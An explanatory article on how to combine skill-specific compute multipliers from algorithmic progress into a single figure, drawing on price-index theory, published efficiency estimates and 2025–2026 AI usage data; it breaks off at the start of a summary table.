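# Fixed-base and chained weighting of algorithmic efficiency gains across AI skills

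## Why one figure for algorithmic progress needs weights

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is the fall, over time, in the computation developers need to train a system to a given level of performance. It adds to the gains from buying more and faster chips. If a new method halves the computation needed, the same data centre can train twice as many systems to that level in the same time. Researchers and forecasters often condense this progress into one number, such as "six times less compute each year".

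A single figure for algorithmic progress has to summarise many tasks. The compute needed to predict text, solve mathematics problems and carry out long software projects has not fallen by the same factor for each, so anyone who produces a single figure must decide how much each task counts and whether to revise those weights as the use of AI changes. Statistical offices face the same two decisions when they measure inflation, and economists have worked on them since the nineteenth century in a field called index-number theory.

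### The quantities involved

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured *algorithmic progress* as the fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. They found that by 2019 developers could match the accuracy of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, with 44 times fewer operations. They held performance constant because raw scores are hard to compare. Different fields use different units, and even within one test a rise from 94.99% to 99.99% is far more impressive than a rise from 89% to 94%.

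Better training data also reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, includes data improvements in its newsletter essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), and therefore prefers the term "software progress". Data may account for the larger part of the savings. In the small training runs reported in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026), data improvements from 2019 to 2025 saved more compute than improvements in model design. The source of a saving does not affect how it should be weighted.

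A *skill* is a kind of task on which testers can score performance, such as guessing the next word of a text the model has never seen. A *threshold* is the fixed level of performance on a skill at which researchers compare compute requirements. Hernandez and Brown used a threshold of 79.1% on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, counting an answer as right if the correct label was among the network's five best guesses. The choice of threshold affects how important algorithms appear. As Epoch AI noted in *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, developers can get an old model to a low threshold just by adding compute, which makes better algorithms look unimportant. With a high threshold, the old model may need an almost unlimited amount of compute, so algorithms appear to explain nearly all of the progress.

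The *unit compute cost* of a skill is the compute needed to reach the threshold with the methods of a given date. If the methods of 2024 need 8 × 10^22 FLOP to reach some score in mathematics, that is the unit compute cost of that skill in 2024. The *compute multiplier* is the factor by which this cost has fallen:

m_i = c_i(old) / c_i(new)

Here i labels the skill, c_i(old) is its unit compute cost with the older methods and c_i(new) is its cost with the newer ones. Researchers also call the multiplier a "compute-equivalent gain". In an example from Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an old algorithm takes three times as much compute as a new one to reach the same error in text prediction, so the new one has a multiplier of 3 on text prediction relative to the old. The multiplier is specific to both the skill and the older algorithm used for comparison.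 Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that the measured rate of progress depends strongly on which older algorithm serves as the reference.

*Effective compute* is physical training compute times the multiplier. If a developer trains a model with 10^25 FLOP and their methods have a multiplier of 3, the effective compute is 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The older methods would have needed that much compute to get the same result.

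Retraining old systems to find c_i(old) is expensive. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) describe a shorter method for techniques that developers apply after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use a web browser. They record the score of a model that has the technique, estimate how much compute a model without it would need to reach the same score, and divide that by the compute actually used. The improved model's score is therefore the threshold. They warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark need not make the technique as useful overall as five times the training compute, because such techniques often help in only one domain. In one extreme case, they estimated that training a model on human examples and preferences gave a multiplier above 3,900 for following instructions but no gain on many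 other language tests.

### Two skills and a basket

Suppose that text prediction and multi-step software work each needed 8 units of compute for a given result at the older date, and that at the newer date the same results need 4 units for text prediction and 1 for software work. The multipliers are 2 and 8, so no single multiplier describes both. A figure of 2 understates the software gain by a factor of four, a figure of 8 overstates the text gain by the same factor, and anything in between is wrong for both.

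A price index deals with the same problem for bread and petrol. The compute needed for one unit of a skill corresponds to its price. The multiplier is the inverse of the change in that compute, so if the compute needed falls to an eighth, the multiplier is 8. The *basket* is the set of skills somebody wants, in the amounts they want. The single figure is the total compute needed for the basket at the old date divided by the total needed at the new date.

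| Basket | Old cost | New cost | Combined multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 text, 1 software | 32 | 13 | 2.5 |
| 1 text, 1 software | 16 | 5 | 3.2 |
| 1 text, 3 software | 32 | 7 | 4.6 |
| 1 text, 4 software | 40 | 8 | 5.0 |

The algorithms are the same in every row. The 5 in the last row is also the plain average of 2 and 8. Averaging the two multipliers therefore gives the right answer only for people who want four units of software work for every unit of text prediction, though a researcher who does this may think they have used no weights.

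The combined multiplier also depends on the level of the costs. If the multipliers stay at 2 and 8 but software work starts at 80 and falls to 10, a basket with one unit of each skill costs 88 at the old date and 14 at the new one, and the combined multiplier rises from 3.2 to 6.3. A skill's effect on the combined multiplier depends on its *weight*, or share, which is the fraction of the basket's total cost that it takes up. A list of multipliers does not include the weights, so whoever combines them has to supply the weights separately.

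The comparison with prices is imperfect because a shopper pays for bread and petrol separately, whereas one training run gives a model many skills together, with no record of how much compute went to each. The amounts in the basket have to come from elsewhere, such as how heavily people use each skill or how much they would pay for it, and careful people can disagree about them.

An index that measures only one skill still has weights, because it gives that skill 100% and every other skill zero. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Pachocki argues that most other techniques in AI merely harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. If so, text prediction is a reasonable stand-in for other skills. But Kaplan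 (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn, among other things, to solve science problems and write code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in perplexity although almost three years separate them, and concludes that the company's progress in those years came almost entirely from the later stages of training. An index based only on perplexity would have barely changed while models learned to reason, which makes it a poor summary of several skills even if it measures text prediction fairly.

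### Holding the basket fixed or updating it

With more than two dates, one must also choose how often to update the basket. One can fix it at a single *base date* and use the same basket every year. Or one can compare each year only with the year before, using a new basket each time, and multiply the yearly results together. Statisticians call the second method chaining.

Fixed-base and chained weighting can give very different answers even in a simple example, where the compute needed for text prediction falls by a factor of eight in the first year and that needed for software work falls by the same factor in the second.

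| Unit compute cost | Start | After year 1 | After year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text prediction | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Software work | 8 | 8 | 1 |

A fixed basket of three units of text and one of software needs 32 units of compute at the start, 11 after one year and 4 after two, so the combined multiplier over the whole period is 8. Any other fixed basket also gives 8, because each skill ends up needing one-eighth of the compute it needed at the start.

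Now suppose that in the second year people want one unit of text and three of software instead. The first year's comparison is still 32 over 11, or about 2.9. The new basket costs 25 at the start of the second year and 4 at the end, a ratio of 6.25. The product of the two ratios is about 18. Each ratio is correct for what people wanted that year, yet the product is more than twice the fall in the cost of either skill. Chaining can also understate the fall. If the second basket had held seven units of text and one of software, the product would have been about 5.5.

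An index with a fixed basket tracks the compute needed for the same list of skills every year. If the compute needed for every skill returned to its old level, the index would too. But the list becomes less relevant as people move to new kinds of work, and a skill that nobody had thought of at the base date gets no weight, however little compute it later needs. A recent base date makes the list fit the present better, but it weights progress in earlier years by wants that nobody had then.

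Chaining keeps each yearly comparison close to actual use, but it gives up the single list of tasks, so the long-run figure may not measure the change in compute needed for any particular set of tasks. The figure of 18 arose because demand shifted toward software work just before software work came to need much less compute. Something similar could easily happen in AI, because developers tend to aim their research at the skills that customers are starting to ask for.

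### Three uses for the figure

How much these faults matter depends on what the figure is for.

Someone comparing two models needs only one basket of skills, their own, and can ignore the years in between. In September 2026 Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on an index that combines many benchmarks. Astra also set a record on the mathematics version of the index, but trailed by 164 to 167 on the software-engineering version. A mathematics department could therefore rightly prefer Astra while a software company prefers Fable. These scores measure capability rather than compute requirements, but in both cases the result depends on how the skills are weighted.

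Anyone comparing this year's progress with last year's has to make sure that a change in the weights is not mistaken for a change in the pace. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examine OpenAI's text-prediction results for 13 models, measured on the same held-out data from the company's own code. The error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Shifting weights cannot be the cause, because the results cover only one skill and use the same test throughout, but for that reason they also cannot represent AI as a whole.

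Trackers who include more skills get different numbers. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that better methods double the effective compute of language models every 8.4 months, which multiplies it by about 2.7 a year. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* puts many tests on a common scale and estimates a multiplier of about 6 a year. The two papers also use different data and statistical methods, so weighting may not explain the whole gap.

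Even for a single skill, the past multiplier may be the wrong input for forecasting what future improvements will be worth. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, shows this with invented numbers. A company trains a model in 2025 with 10^25 FLOP and a better one in 2026 with 3 × 10^25. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, so the year's multiplier is about 3. But some methods save more at larger scale, so a different multiplier is needed to forecast a period in which AI systems rapidly improve their own software while the supply of chips barely grows. The relevant comparison is then a model trained with 2026 methods on the 2025 budget. The 2025 methods could match that model with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the multiplier drops to 2.5.

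Weights raise a similar problem for forecasts. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* uses effective compute to discuss the first year after AI systems fully automate AI research. The skills that matter that year may have had little weight in any past basket. A forecaster who carries over an average from earlier years assumes, usually without saying so, that the old weights will still apply.

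## Measuring a multiplier and a weight for each skill

Combining several skills into one figure requires a compute multiplier and a weight for each skill. Weights are harder to get than multipliers. Researchers have measured many multipliers, though their methods often give conflicting results.

### Finding the least compute that reaches a threshold

To measure a skill's multiplier, we choose a performance threshold, find the least training compute anyone had used to reach it by each date, and divide the earlier amount by the later one. In 2020, OpenAI published a series of these minimum amounts for the AlexNet threshold in image recognition. The series is in teraflop/s-days, each equal to a trillion operations per second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10^16 FLOP.

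| System | Date | Training compute | Multiplier since AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 3.1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 0.71 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 0.28 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 0.15 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 0.12 | 25 |
| EfficientNet | May 2019 | 0.069 | 44 |

The multiplier rose from 11 to 21 within three months in 2017 and then took almost two years to double again, so an annual rate depends on the start and end dates chosen. The series includes only each system's final training run, not the experiments that led up to it.

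OpenAI's figures for other skills cover shorter periods. In English-to-French translation, the Transformer (the design behind today's language models) beat a system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute. AlphaZero reached AlphaGo Zero's level at the board game Go with 8 times less compute after one year. A rerun of OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 needed 5 times less compute after three months. The annual rates are about 1.7 for vision, 3.9 for translation, 8 for Go and 625 for Dota 2. The Dota 2 rate is useless for an index because it would hold only if three more improvements of the same size had followed in the next nine months.

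Short windows also give implausible annual multipliers for recent models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* mentions that OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. If that gain repeated every month for a year, the multiplier would be 5^12, or about 244 million. An index builder therefore needs windows of a year or more, preferably the same window for every skill.

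Much cleaner data now exist for small models. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* analyses the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a language model to a fixed prediction error on web text as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The chips stay the same, so training time falls only because contestants improve the software, and they document every record. Gundlach cautions that the contest misses improvements that help only in larger models, and that some contestants tune their entries to the test.

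### Text prediction, knowledge and mathematics

Retraining old models is expensive, so most researchers collect the scores of existing models and use statistics to separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute.

The best-known estimate for text prediction comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* and is now mainly of historical interest. Its data are 231 models from 2012 to 2023, with scores on Wikipedia text and on an older collection called the Penn Treebank. In simplified notation, the equation is

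L = (A / N^α) · e^(−a·t) + (B / D^β) · e^(−b·t)

L is the prediction error, N the number of adjustable model parameters, D the amount of training text and t the years since a reference date. The constants α and β describe how much a larger model or more text reduces the error, and a and b describe how much the error falls each year when N and D are held constant. A newer model therefore behaves as if N had grown at the rate a/α and D at the rate b/β. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute.

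The fitted rates gave a doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, equivalent to an annual multiplier between 1.8 and 6.3. After a data update, Epoch AI reports a much wider interval for the multiplier, from 1.5 to 64, around the same central estimate of about 3. The data exclude everything developers do after the main training run. Even so, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still takes its figure of 2 to 6 times a year from a 2024 study.

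This estimate already averages progress across three similar collections of text. The researchers compared about 90 versions of the equation. One that allowed a separate rate of progress for each collection predicted new data marginally better, but they preferred a version with a single rate because it used fewer parameters and was easier to interpret. A single rate is sensible for such similar collections, but for skills as different as text prediction and software work, it would hide the differences that an index has to weigh.

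Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, applied one method to two skills, which makes their comparison more useful than two numbers from different papers. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and explained each model's score by its training compute, its release period, its developer and a remainder specific to the model. They put scores on the log-odds scale, where a score y becomes ln(y / (1 − y)). If a tenfold increase in compute raises the log-odds by β, and a later release date raises them by δ, the multiplier is

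M = 10^(δ/β)

On MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, δ was 0.692 and β was 0.789, so M is about 7.5. On MATH Level 5, a set of difficult competition problems, M was 11. The midpoints of the first and last periods are about 1.6 years apart, so the annual multipliers are roughly 3.5 for MMLU-Pro and 4.4 for MATH Level 5. Mertens and colleagues suspect that some developers had specifically targeted mathematics.

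In the data from Mertens and colleagues, the multiplier also depends heavily on whose methods count. The figure of 7.5 includes only improvements that the whole field shared. When they instead looked for the smallest model to score 15% on MMLU-Pro (after correcting for guesses), the compute it needed had fallen by a factor of 50 among major developers, and by almost 8,000 when the sample included small developers. All three numbers come from the same exam over roughly the same years. An index that used the shared figure for one skill and the smallest-model figure for another would mostly reflect the difference in measurement method.

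Another approach is to hold compute fixed and check whether scores rise. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at each level of training compute. They fitted this curve to models from one period and checked it against models from the next, up to March 2025. The old curve still held on four of six tests, including MMLU-Pro and the science exam GPQA. Newer models kept exceeding it in mathematics and, to a lesser extent, in following instructions. The multiplier for the best methods had therefore barely risen in those months for four of the skills, but had clearly risen for mathematics.

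The dates explain most of the apparent contradiction between a flat result on MMLU-Pro and a multiplier of 7.5. In the regression by Mertens and colleagues, models from late 2023 to mid-2024 already had a δ of 0.702, slightly above the 0.692 of the final period. Nearly all of the shared gain had therefore arrived by mid-2024, when the comparisons by Zhang and colleagues begin. Both teams drew heavily on the same public leaderboard, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had used independent data.

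### What reasoning models added

Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models because they had no data on the compute such models use while answering. Developers train reasoning models, largely by reinforcement learning, to write out long intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch AI estimated these models' contribution in August 2025. It fitted an S-shaped curve to the training compute and benchmark scores of OpenAI's earlier models, then used the curve to estimate how many times more compute GPT-4o would have needed to match its likely successor o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

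The multiplier was about 9 on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, and on the order of 10 on both MATH Level 5 and a mock version of the AIME, an American mathematics contest. The analysts repeated the exercise with two of Anthropic's models, assuming that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was essentially Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training, and got multipliers from 1 to 100, centred near 10. For the version with the longest reasoning, the multiplier on the mock AIME was four times the one on GPQA Diamond.

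Other skills gained much less. On about 10% of the benchmarks where Epoch AI could compare reasoning models with ordinary ones, the reasoning models showed essentially no improvement. They barely stood out on GeoBench, a test of guessing where someone took a photograph, or on a test of creative writing. For such skills, the multiplier from reasoning training is about 1. Epoch AI's analysts think skills differ partly because a computer can check some answers more easily than others, and checkable answers give a clear signal to train on. Benchmarks tend to consist of checkable questions, so an average over benchmarks probably overstates the gain across everything people do with AI.

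The factor of 10 also leaves out the added cost of running the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens (words or pieces of words) as its predecessor, and its extended reasoning mode multiplied that by another 10 to 20. Epoch AI attributes roughly half of the measured gain to the training and half to the longer answers. The developer saves training compute, but someone has to pay for the extra compute used in each answer.

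### Training compute and the price of answers

Running a trained model is called *inference*. Its price is easier to observe than training compute because companies publish it. But the price can fall when chips get cheaper or competition reduces profit margins, even if algorithms haven't improved.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these causes. They gathered prices from April 2024 to late 2025 and multiplied each model's price per token by the number of tokens it used on a whole benchmark, because reasoning models may have a low price per token and still cost more per question. They then estimated how fast the price of a given score fell, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. On GPQA Diamond and the mock AIME, the price fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. When they included all models, the declines were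 almost a factor of two smaller.

The software engineering data came from SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real programs, and included only 21 price points from 19 models, compared with 138 points for GPQA Diamond. The average decline looked similar, but the uncertainty was so wide that the data are also compatible with no progress. This is a serious gap for an index that includes agentic work, where models carry out many steps with software tools, because software work is likely to have a large weight.

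To remove the effect of profit margins, Gundlach and colleagues used open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these models, so competition keeps their price close to the cost of the hardware. They then divided the yearly fall in the models' prices by the fall in hardware prices. This left a factor of about 3 per year, which they interpret as algorithmic progress in inference.

Three is also the usual figure for training compute, but the match doesn't confirm either estimate, because they measure different quantities. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, lists both beside a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of 4 times a year, which is a halving time of 6 months. The training compute estimate has a halving time of 8 months and covers text prediction up to 2023. The other has a halving time of 7½ months and covers the cost of answering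 exam questions between April 2024 and late 2025. Reasoning training lowers the training compute needed but can raise the cost of answering, so an index builder has to choose one of these quantities and use it for every skill.

### Averaging over levels of performance

Multipliers also vary within a skill. In *The Price of Progress*, the price of the best scores on GPQA Diamond fell by a factor of 31 a year, while the price of the lowest fell by a factor of 1.7. A single multiplier for science questions has to average over these score levels, which requires another set of weights.

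*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a study by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI, shows how much estimates of algorithmic progress can vary. "Catch-up" progress is the fall in the compute needed for a capability after somebody has first reached it. The study combined estimates of training compute for models from 2023 to 2025 with their scores on an index of ten benchmarks. For each level on that index (5 points, 10 points and so on), it tracked the least compute that had reached the level so far and fitted a line to estimate the annual decline.

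The twelve levels with a usable line had annual multipliers from about 2 to about 30,000. The table combines these twelve lines in several ways.

| Way of combining the levels | Annual multiplier |
|---|---|
| Average fraction of compute still needed, equal weights | 10 |
| Median | 16 |
| Average of logarithms, equal weights | 30 |
| Average of logarithms, the study's own weights | 57 |
| Plain average of the multipliers, equal weights | 2,500 |

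The headline figures of 16 and 60 come from the second and fourth rows. The study's weights, which are openly subjective, range from 5 to 9 for the lower nine levels and are zero for the highest levels, which few models had reached. The first row has the clearest meaning as a basket. Someone who spent equal amounts of compute on each level at the start would need about a tenth of the total a year later. The last row has no such meaning, and its value is enormous only because one level dominates it.

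Excluding that level, 45 points, also lowers the study's preferred figure, the weighted average, from 57 to 25. The line for this level starts with Grok 3, which had an unusually large training budget. About a week later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less compute, but the study acknowledges that nobody had improved algorithms tenfold in a week. Removing only Grok 3 does not fix the problem, because the remaining models still give a multiplier of about 3,000 a year.

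Catch-up progress is also easier than progress at the frontier. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one (*distillation*), and the usual accounts leave out the compute used to train the large model. In an example from Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger BERT with 3% of the training compute. That saving is real for anyone who already has BERT, but it is unsuitable for forecasting how quickly the best models will improve.

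MIRI estimates overall catch-up progress at 20× a year (80% interval 2× to 200×). In a 2026 review, Epoch AI estimated total software progress at about 10× a year (80% interval 2× to 50×) and noted that no existing estimate fully captures improvements made after the main training run. With ranges this wide, the uncertainty in a single multiplier can be larger than the effect of any reasonable change in the weights, so it makes sense to carry a low and a high multiplier for each skill through the whole calculation.

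### One training run produces every skill

Skill weights are hard to derive from training compute because it is what economists call a *joint cost*. A farmer who raises sheep for wool and meat cannot say how much of the feed went into the wool. A training run is an extreme case because the same operations improve a model's text prediction, mathematics and programming.

Suppose a developer uses 10^25 FLOP on a training run, and the resulting model just reaches the chosen thresholds for text prediction, mathematics and software work. If no run using less compute would reach any of these thresholds, the unit compute cost of each skill is 10^25 FLOP. The three costs add up to 3 × 10^25 FLOP, three times what the developer used. Assigning a third of the compute to each skill gives the correct total, but the split is artificial, because a developer who gave up on mathematics would not save a third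 of the compute.

Compute from later stages of training is easier to divide among skills. A developer who runs reinforcement learning separately on mathematics problems and programming tasks could record the compute for each, although practice on one may well improve the other. Little of this information is public. Even if it were, the skills would still share the compute of the main training run, so somebody would have to *impute* (estimate indirectly) each skill's share.

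Many published indices weight skills implicitly. An index that averages ten benchmarks gives each a weight of one-tenth, whatever skills the benchmarks measure. Epoch AI uses a more elaborate method to put many tests on a common scale, but its developers point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight. They also believe that their collection leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) provides separate scores for the two skills and a tool for designing a custom version of the index, which at least makes the choice of weights visible.

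Spending on inference is a more promising source of weights. Each request uses a countable number of tokens at a known price, and a platform can sort requests by task. Each task's share of spending is a proper cost share for an index of inference prices. An index of training compute can use the same shares if we assume that a skill's importance in training is proportional to what users later spend on it. Developers train models to sell them, so this assumption is reasonable for mathematics or programming, but it works badly for text prediction. Nobody buys a low prediction error for its own sake, so its share of spending would be close to zero, even though the skills people do pay for depend on it.

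### Fixed quantities and fixed shares

"Keeping the weights fixed" can mean two different things. One can fix the *quantities*, so that the basket always contains the same amount of each skill. Or one can fix the *shares*, so that each skill always takes up the same fraction of total cost. If s_i is the share of skill i at the older date and m_i is its multiplier, the combined multipliers are

fixed quantities: M = 1 / (s_1/m_1 + s_2/m_2 + ...)

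fixed shares: M = m_1^(s_1) × m_2^(s_2) × ...

In the earlier example, text prediction and software work cost the same at first and have multipliers of 2 and 8. The basket holds one unit of each, so each has a 50% share at the older date. Holding quantities fixed gives a combined multiplier of 3.2, as before, while holding shares fixed gives 4, the square root of 2 × 8.

The fixed-quantity calculation assumes that people go on wanting one unit of each skill, however little compute software work needs. Software work's share of the compute then falls from 50% to 20%, and to 6% if the same multipliers apply for another year. The combined multiplier for that second year is about 2.4, close to the multiplier of the skill that improves more slowly. The fixed-share calculation assumes that people keep using half their compute for software work. Since each unit needs an eighth of the compute, they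 get eight times as much software work. The combined multiplier is 4 in both years.

An index builder who finds that programming makes up 50% of use therefore needs to know whether that means 50% of tasks or 50% of cost. Using a share of tasks in either formula gives a wrong answer unless every task costs the same.

### Usage data from 2025 and 2026

Actual use has followed neither assumption. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to over 300 models from different companies. Reasoning models handled a negligible share of the traffic at the beginning of 2025 and more than half by November. Programming rose from about 11% of tokens to more than 50%. The average input grew from about 1,500 tokens per request to more than 6,000, and a growing share of the traffic came from requests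 in which the model used an outside tool.

The direction of the shift is convincing because several separate measurements agree on it. The starting point for programming is less certain, because OpenRouter has labelled requests by task consistently only since May 2025, which leaves little evidence for an "early 2025" figure. It labels about 0.25% of requests, judging each by at most its first 1,000 characters, and only for customers who agreed to this in return for a discount. The data exclude people who run small models on their own computers. The weights also depend on which models are counted. Roleplay made up about 52% of the tokens on open models, and few people would give it that much weight in an index of AI progress.

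Another problem with the share of reasoning models is that it counts every token these models handle, whether or not the task called for reasoning. When companies release new models mainly as reasoning models, this share rises even if customers' requests don't change. It therefore measures which products people use, and only indirectly which skills they want.

Counting tokens also gives some tasks a larger share than counting requests does. According to Aubakirova and colleagues, programming prompts are three to four times as long as general ones. If programming accounts for half of all tokens and its requests are that much longer, it accounts for only 20 to 25% of requests. The gap is far larger for agents. In *Distilling Answer Set Programming Theories from Large Language Models* (2026), researchers had models write logical rules for answering questions about images. On one set of images,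 Claude Sonnet 4.6 took in about 56,000 tokens per sample when it answered in one go and about 11.8 million when it worked as an agent. Much of that may be text that the agent reread from temporary storage, for which providers usually charge less, so the cost is not proportional to the tokens either.

A user can change a task's token count by changing a setting. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) reports that switching on reasoning multiplied output tokens by 10 to 14 on the same office-style tasks. One model used more than ten times as many tokens, and its accuracy rose from 49.1% to 62.5%. In *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), intermediate reasoning made up a median of 94.7% of the cost of generated text in test runs with reasoning switched on. For GPT-5.5 on GPQA Diamond, the share rose from 76.7% to 85.5% when the testers raised the effort setting by one step.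 An index with token weights would have recorded this as a shift towards reasoning, even though the questions were the same.

An index that lists reasoning and agentic work as separate skills also needs a boundary between them. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) breaks down the output of models working as agents. For one reasoning model, a version of Google's Gemma, intermediate reasoning made up 46% to 68% of the output, depending on the task. For a version of Alibaba's Qwen, it made up 29% to 41%, and instructions to outside tools made up more than half in four of five kinds of task. The same piece of software work therefore falls under both skills. Counting all of its tokens twice would inflate both shares, so it is safer to define skills by the finished task, such as a repaired program or a solved problem, and to treat reasoning as part of the resources used to complete it.

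Evidence on finished work is scarcer. Epoch AI found that the share of working days on which the developers of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, completed a very large contribution rose from about 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8% a year later. This comes closer to measuring the quantity of software work than a token count does, but it covers a single project at a company with unusually good access to AI.

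The choice between these measures can matter as much as the multipliers. Suppose that better methods reduced the compute needed for programming tenfold and did nothing for any other task, and that the index uses fixed shares. Weighting programming by its share of tokens, 50%, gives a combined multiplier of 10^0.5, or about 3.2, while weighting it by its share of requests, 20 to 25%, gives between 1.6 and 1.8. Neither is a true cost share. To get one for an index of inference prices, the index builder would multiply the tokens in each category by the prices customers paid, with separate prices for input, stored input and output. Models that a company gives away during a launch would then have zero weight, however many tokens they handle.

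## Comparing two dates with old weights, new weights or both

Someone who has a compute multiplier and a cost share for every skill can compare two dates. Each multiplier covers the whole period, but the shares belong to particular dates, and people divide their compute differently at the start and end. An index can use the old shares, the new shares or a mixture. The IMF's *Consumer Price Index Manual* (2025) covers the standard formulas for prices.

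In an invented two-year example, the compute needed falls each year by a factor of 2 for text prediction, 4 for reasoning and 5 for agentic work. Over the two years, users move their spending toward the two skills that improve faster.

| Skill | Multiplier per year | Multiplier over two years | Share at start | Share after year 1 | Share after year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text prediction | 2 | 4 | 80% | 50% | 20% |
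| Reasoning | 4 | 16 | 15% | 35% | 35% |
| Agentic work | 5 | 25 | 5% | 15% | 45% |

A direct comparison uses only the first and last dates. The shares after year 1 matter only to someone who chains the two years.

### Four formulas

The oldest approach is to keep the old basket of goods. In 1707 an English bishop, William Fleetwood, compared an Oxford student's cost of living in 1460 and 1707 by pricing the same wheat, beer and cloth at both dates. In 1871 Étienne Laspeyres proposed using the basket people bought at the earlier date (Diewert 1993, *The Early History of Price Index Research*).

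Suppose users spend 100 units of compute at the start: 80 on text prediction, 15 on reasoning and 5 on agentic work. With the new methods, the same work needs 80/4 = 20 units for text, 15/16 = 0.94 for reasoning and 5/25 = 0.2 for agentic work, or 21.14 in total. The Laspeyres multiplier is 100/21.14 = 4.73. In general,

M_L = 1 / Σ [s_i(old) / m_i]

where Σ means "add up over all skills" and s_i(old) is the share of skill i at the older date. This is the fixed-quantity formula again. It is a harmonic mean, so small multipliers dominate it. Text prediction takes up 20 of the 21.14 units that remain, so even if reasoning and agentic work became free, the result would rise only to 5.

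In 1874 Hermann Paasche proposed using the basket of the later date instead. If users spend 100 units at the end, they put 20 into text, 35 into reasoning and 45 into agentic work. The old methods would have needed 20 × 4 = 80 units for that text, 35 × 16 = 560 for the reasoning and 45 × 25 = 1,125 for the agentic work. The total is 1,765, so the Paasche multiplier is 17.65:

M_P = Σ [s_i(new) × m_i]

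This is an arithmetic mean, and large multipliers dominate it. Agentic work contributes 11.25 of the 17.65.

Both figures are correct. Better methods cut the compute needed for the old mix of work by a factor of 4.73 and for the new mix by a factor of 17.65. People who want a single number usually average the two, and the arithmetic mean is (4.73 + 17.65)/2 = 11.19. But the arithmetic mean gives a different result when we run the comparison backwards, from the new date to the old. The backward Laspeyres multiplier is 1/17.65, the backward Paasche multiplier is 1/4.73, and their arithmetic mean is 0.134, which implies a forward multiplier of 1/0.134 = 7.46 from the same data.

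The geometric mean avoids this contradiction. It gives 9.14 forwards and 1/9.14 backwards:

M_F = √(M_L × M_P) = √(4.73 × 17.65) = 9.14

Arthur Bowley suggested this average in 1899, but it is named after Irving Fisher, who promoted it in the 1920s. Diewert and Shimizu (2025), in *Challenges in Consumer Price Index Construction*, note that among symmetric averages of Laspeyres and Paasche that double when both double, only Fisher's gives consistent results whichever date comes first. They also list 21 properties that one might want from a price index, and only Fisher's formula has them all. It lacks a 22nd property, that a comparison made in two steps, through a date in between, should match the direct one.

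The Törnqvist index averages the shares instead of the results. The economist Henri Theil justified it with a thought experiment, which carries over to compute as follows. Pick a unit of compute at random from those that users spent at the old date, and write down the logarithm of the multiplier for the skill it went to. The expected value is 0.80 × ln 4 + 0.15 × ln 16 + 0.05 × ln 25 = 1.686, which corresponds to a multiplier of 5.40. Picking from the compute spent at the new date gives 2.696, or a multiplier of 14.82. Theil considered the two dates equally valid, so he averaged the logarithms:

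M_T = exp Σ ½ [s_i(old) + s_i(new)] ln m_i

Here exp turns the logarithm back into an ordinary number. The average shares in the example are 50%, 25% and 25%, so the Törnqvist multiplier is 4^0.5 × 16^0.25 × 25^0.25 = 2 × 2 × 2.24 = 8.94.

| Formula | Weights | Multiplier over two years | Equivalent per year |
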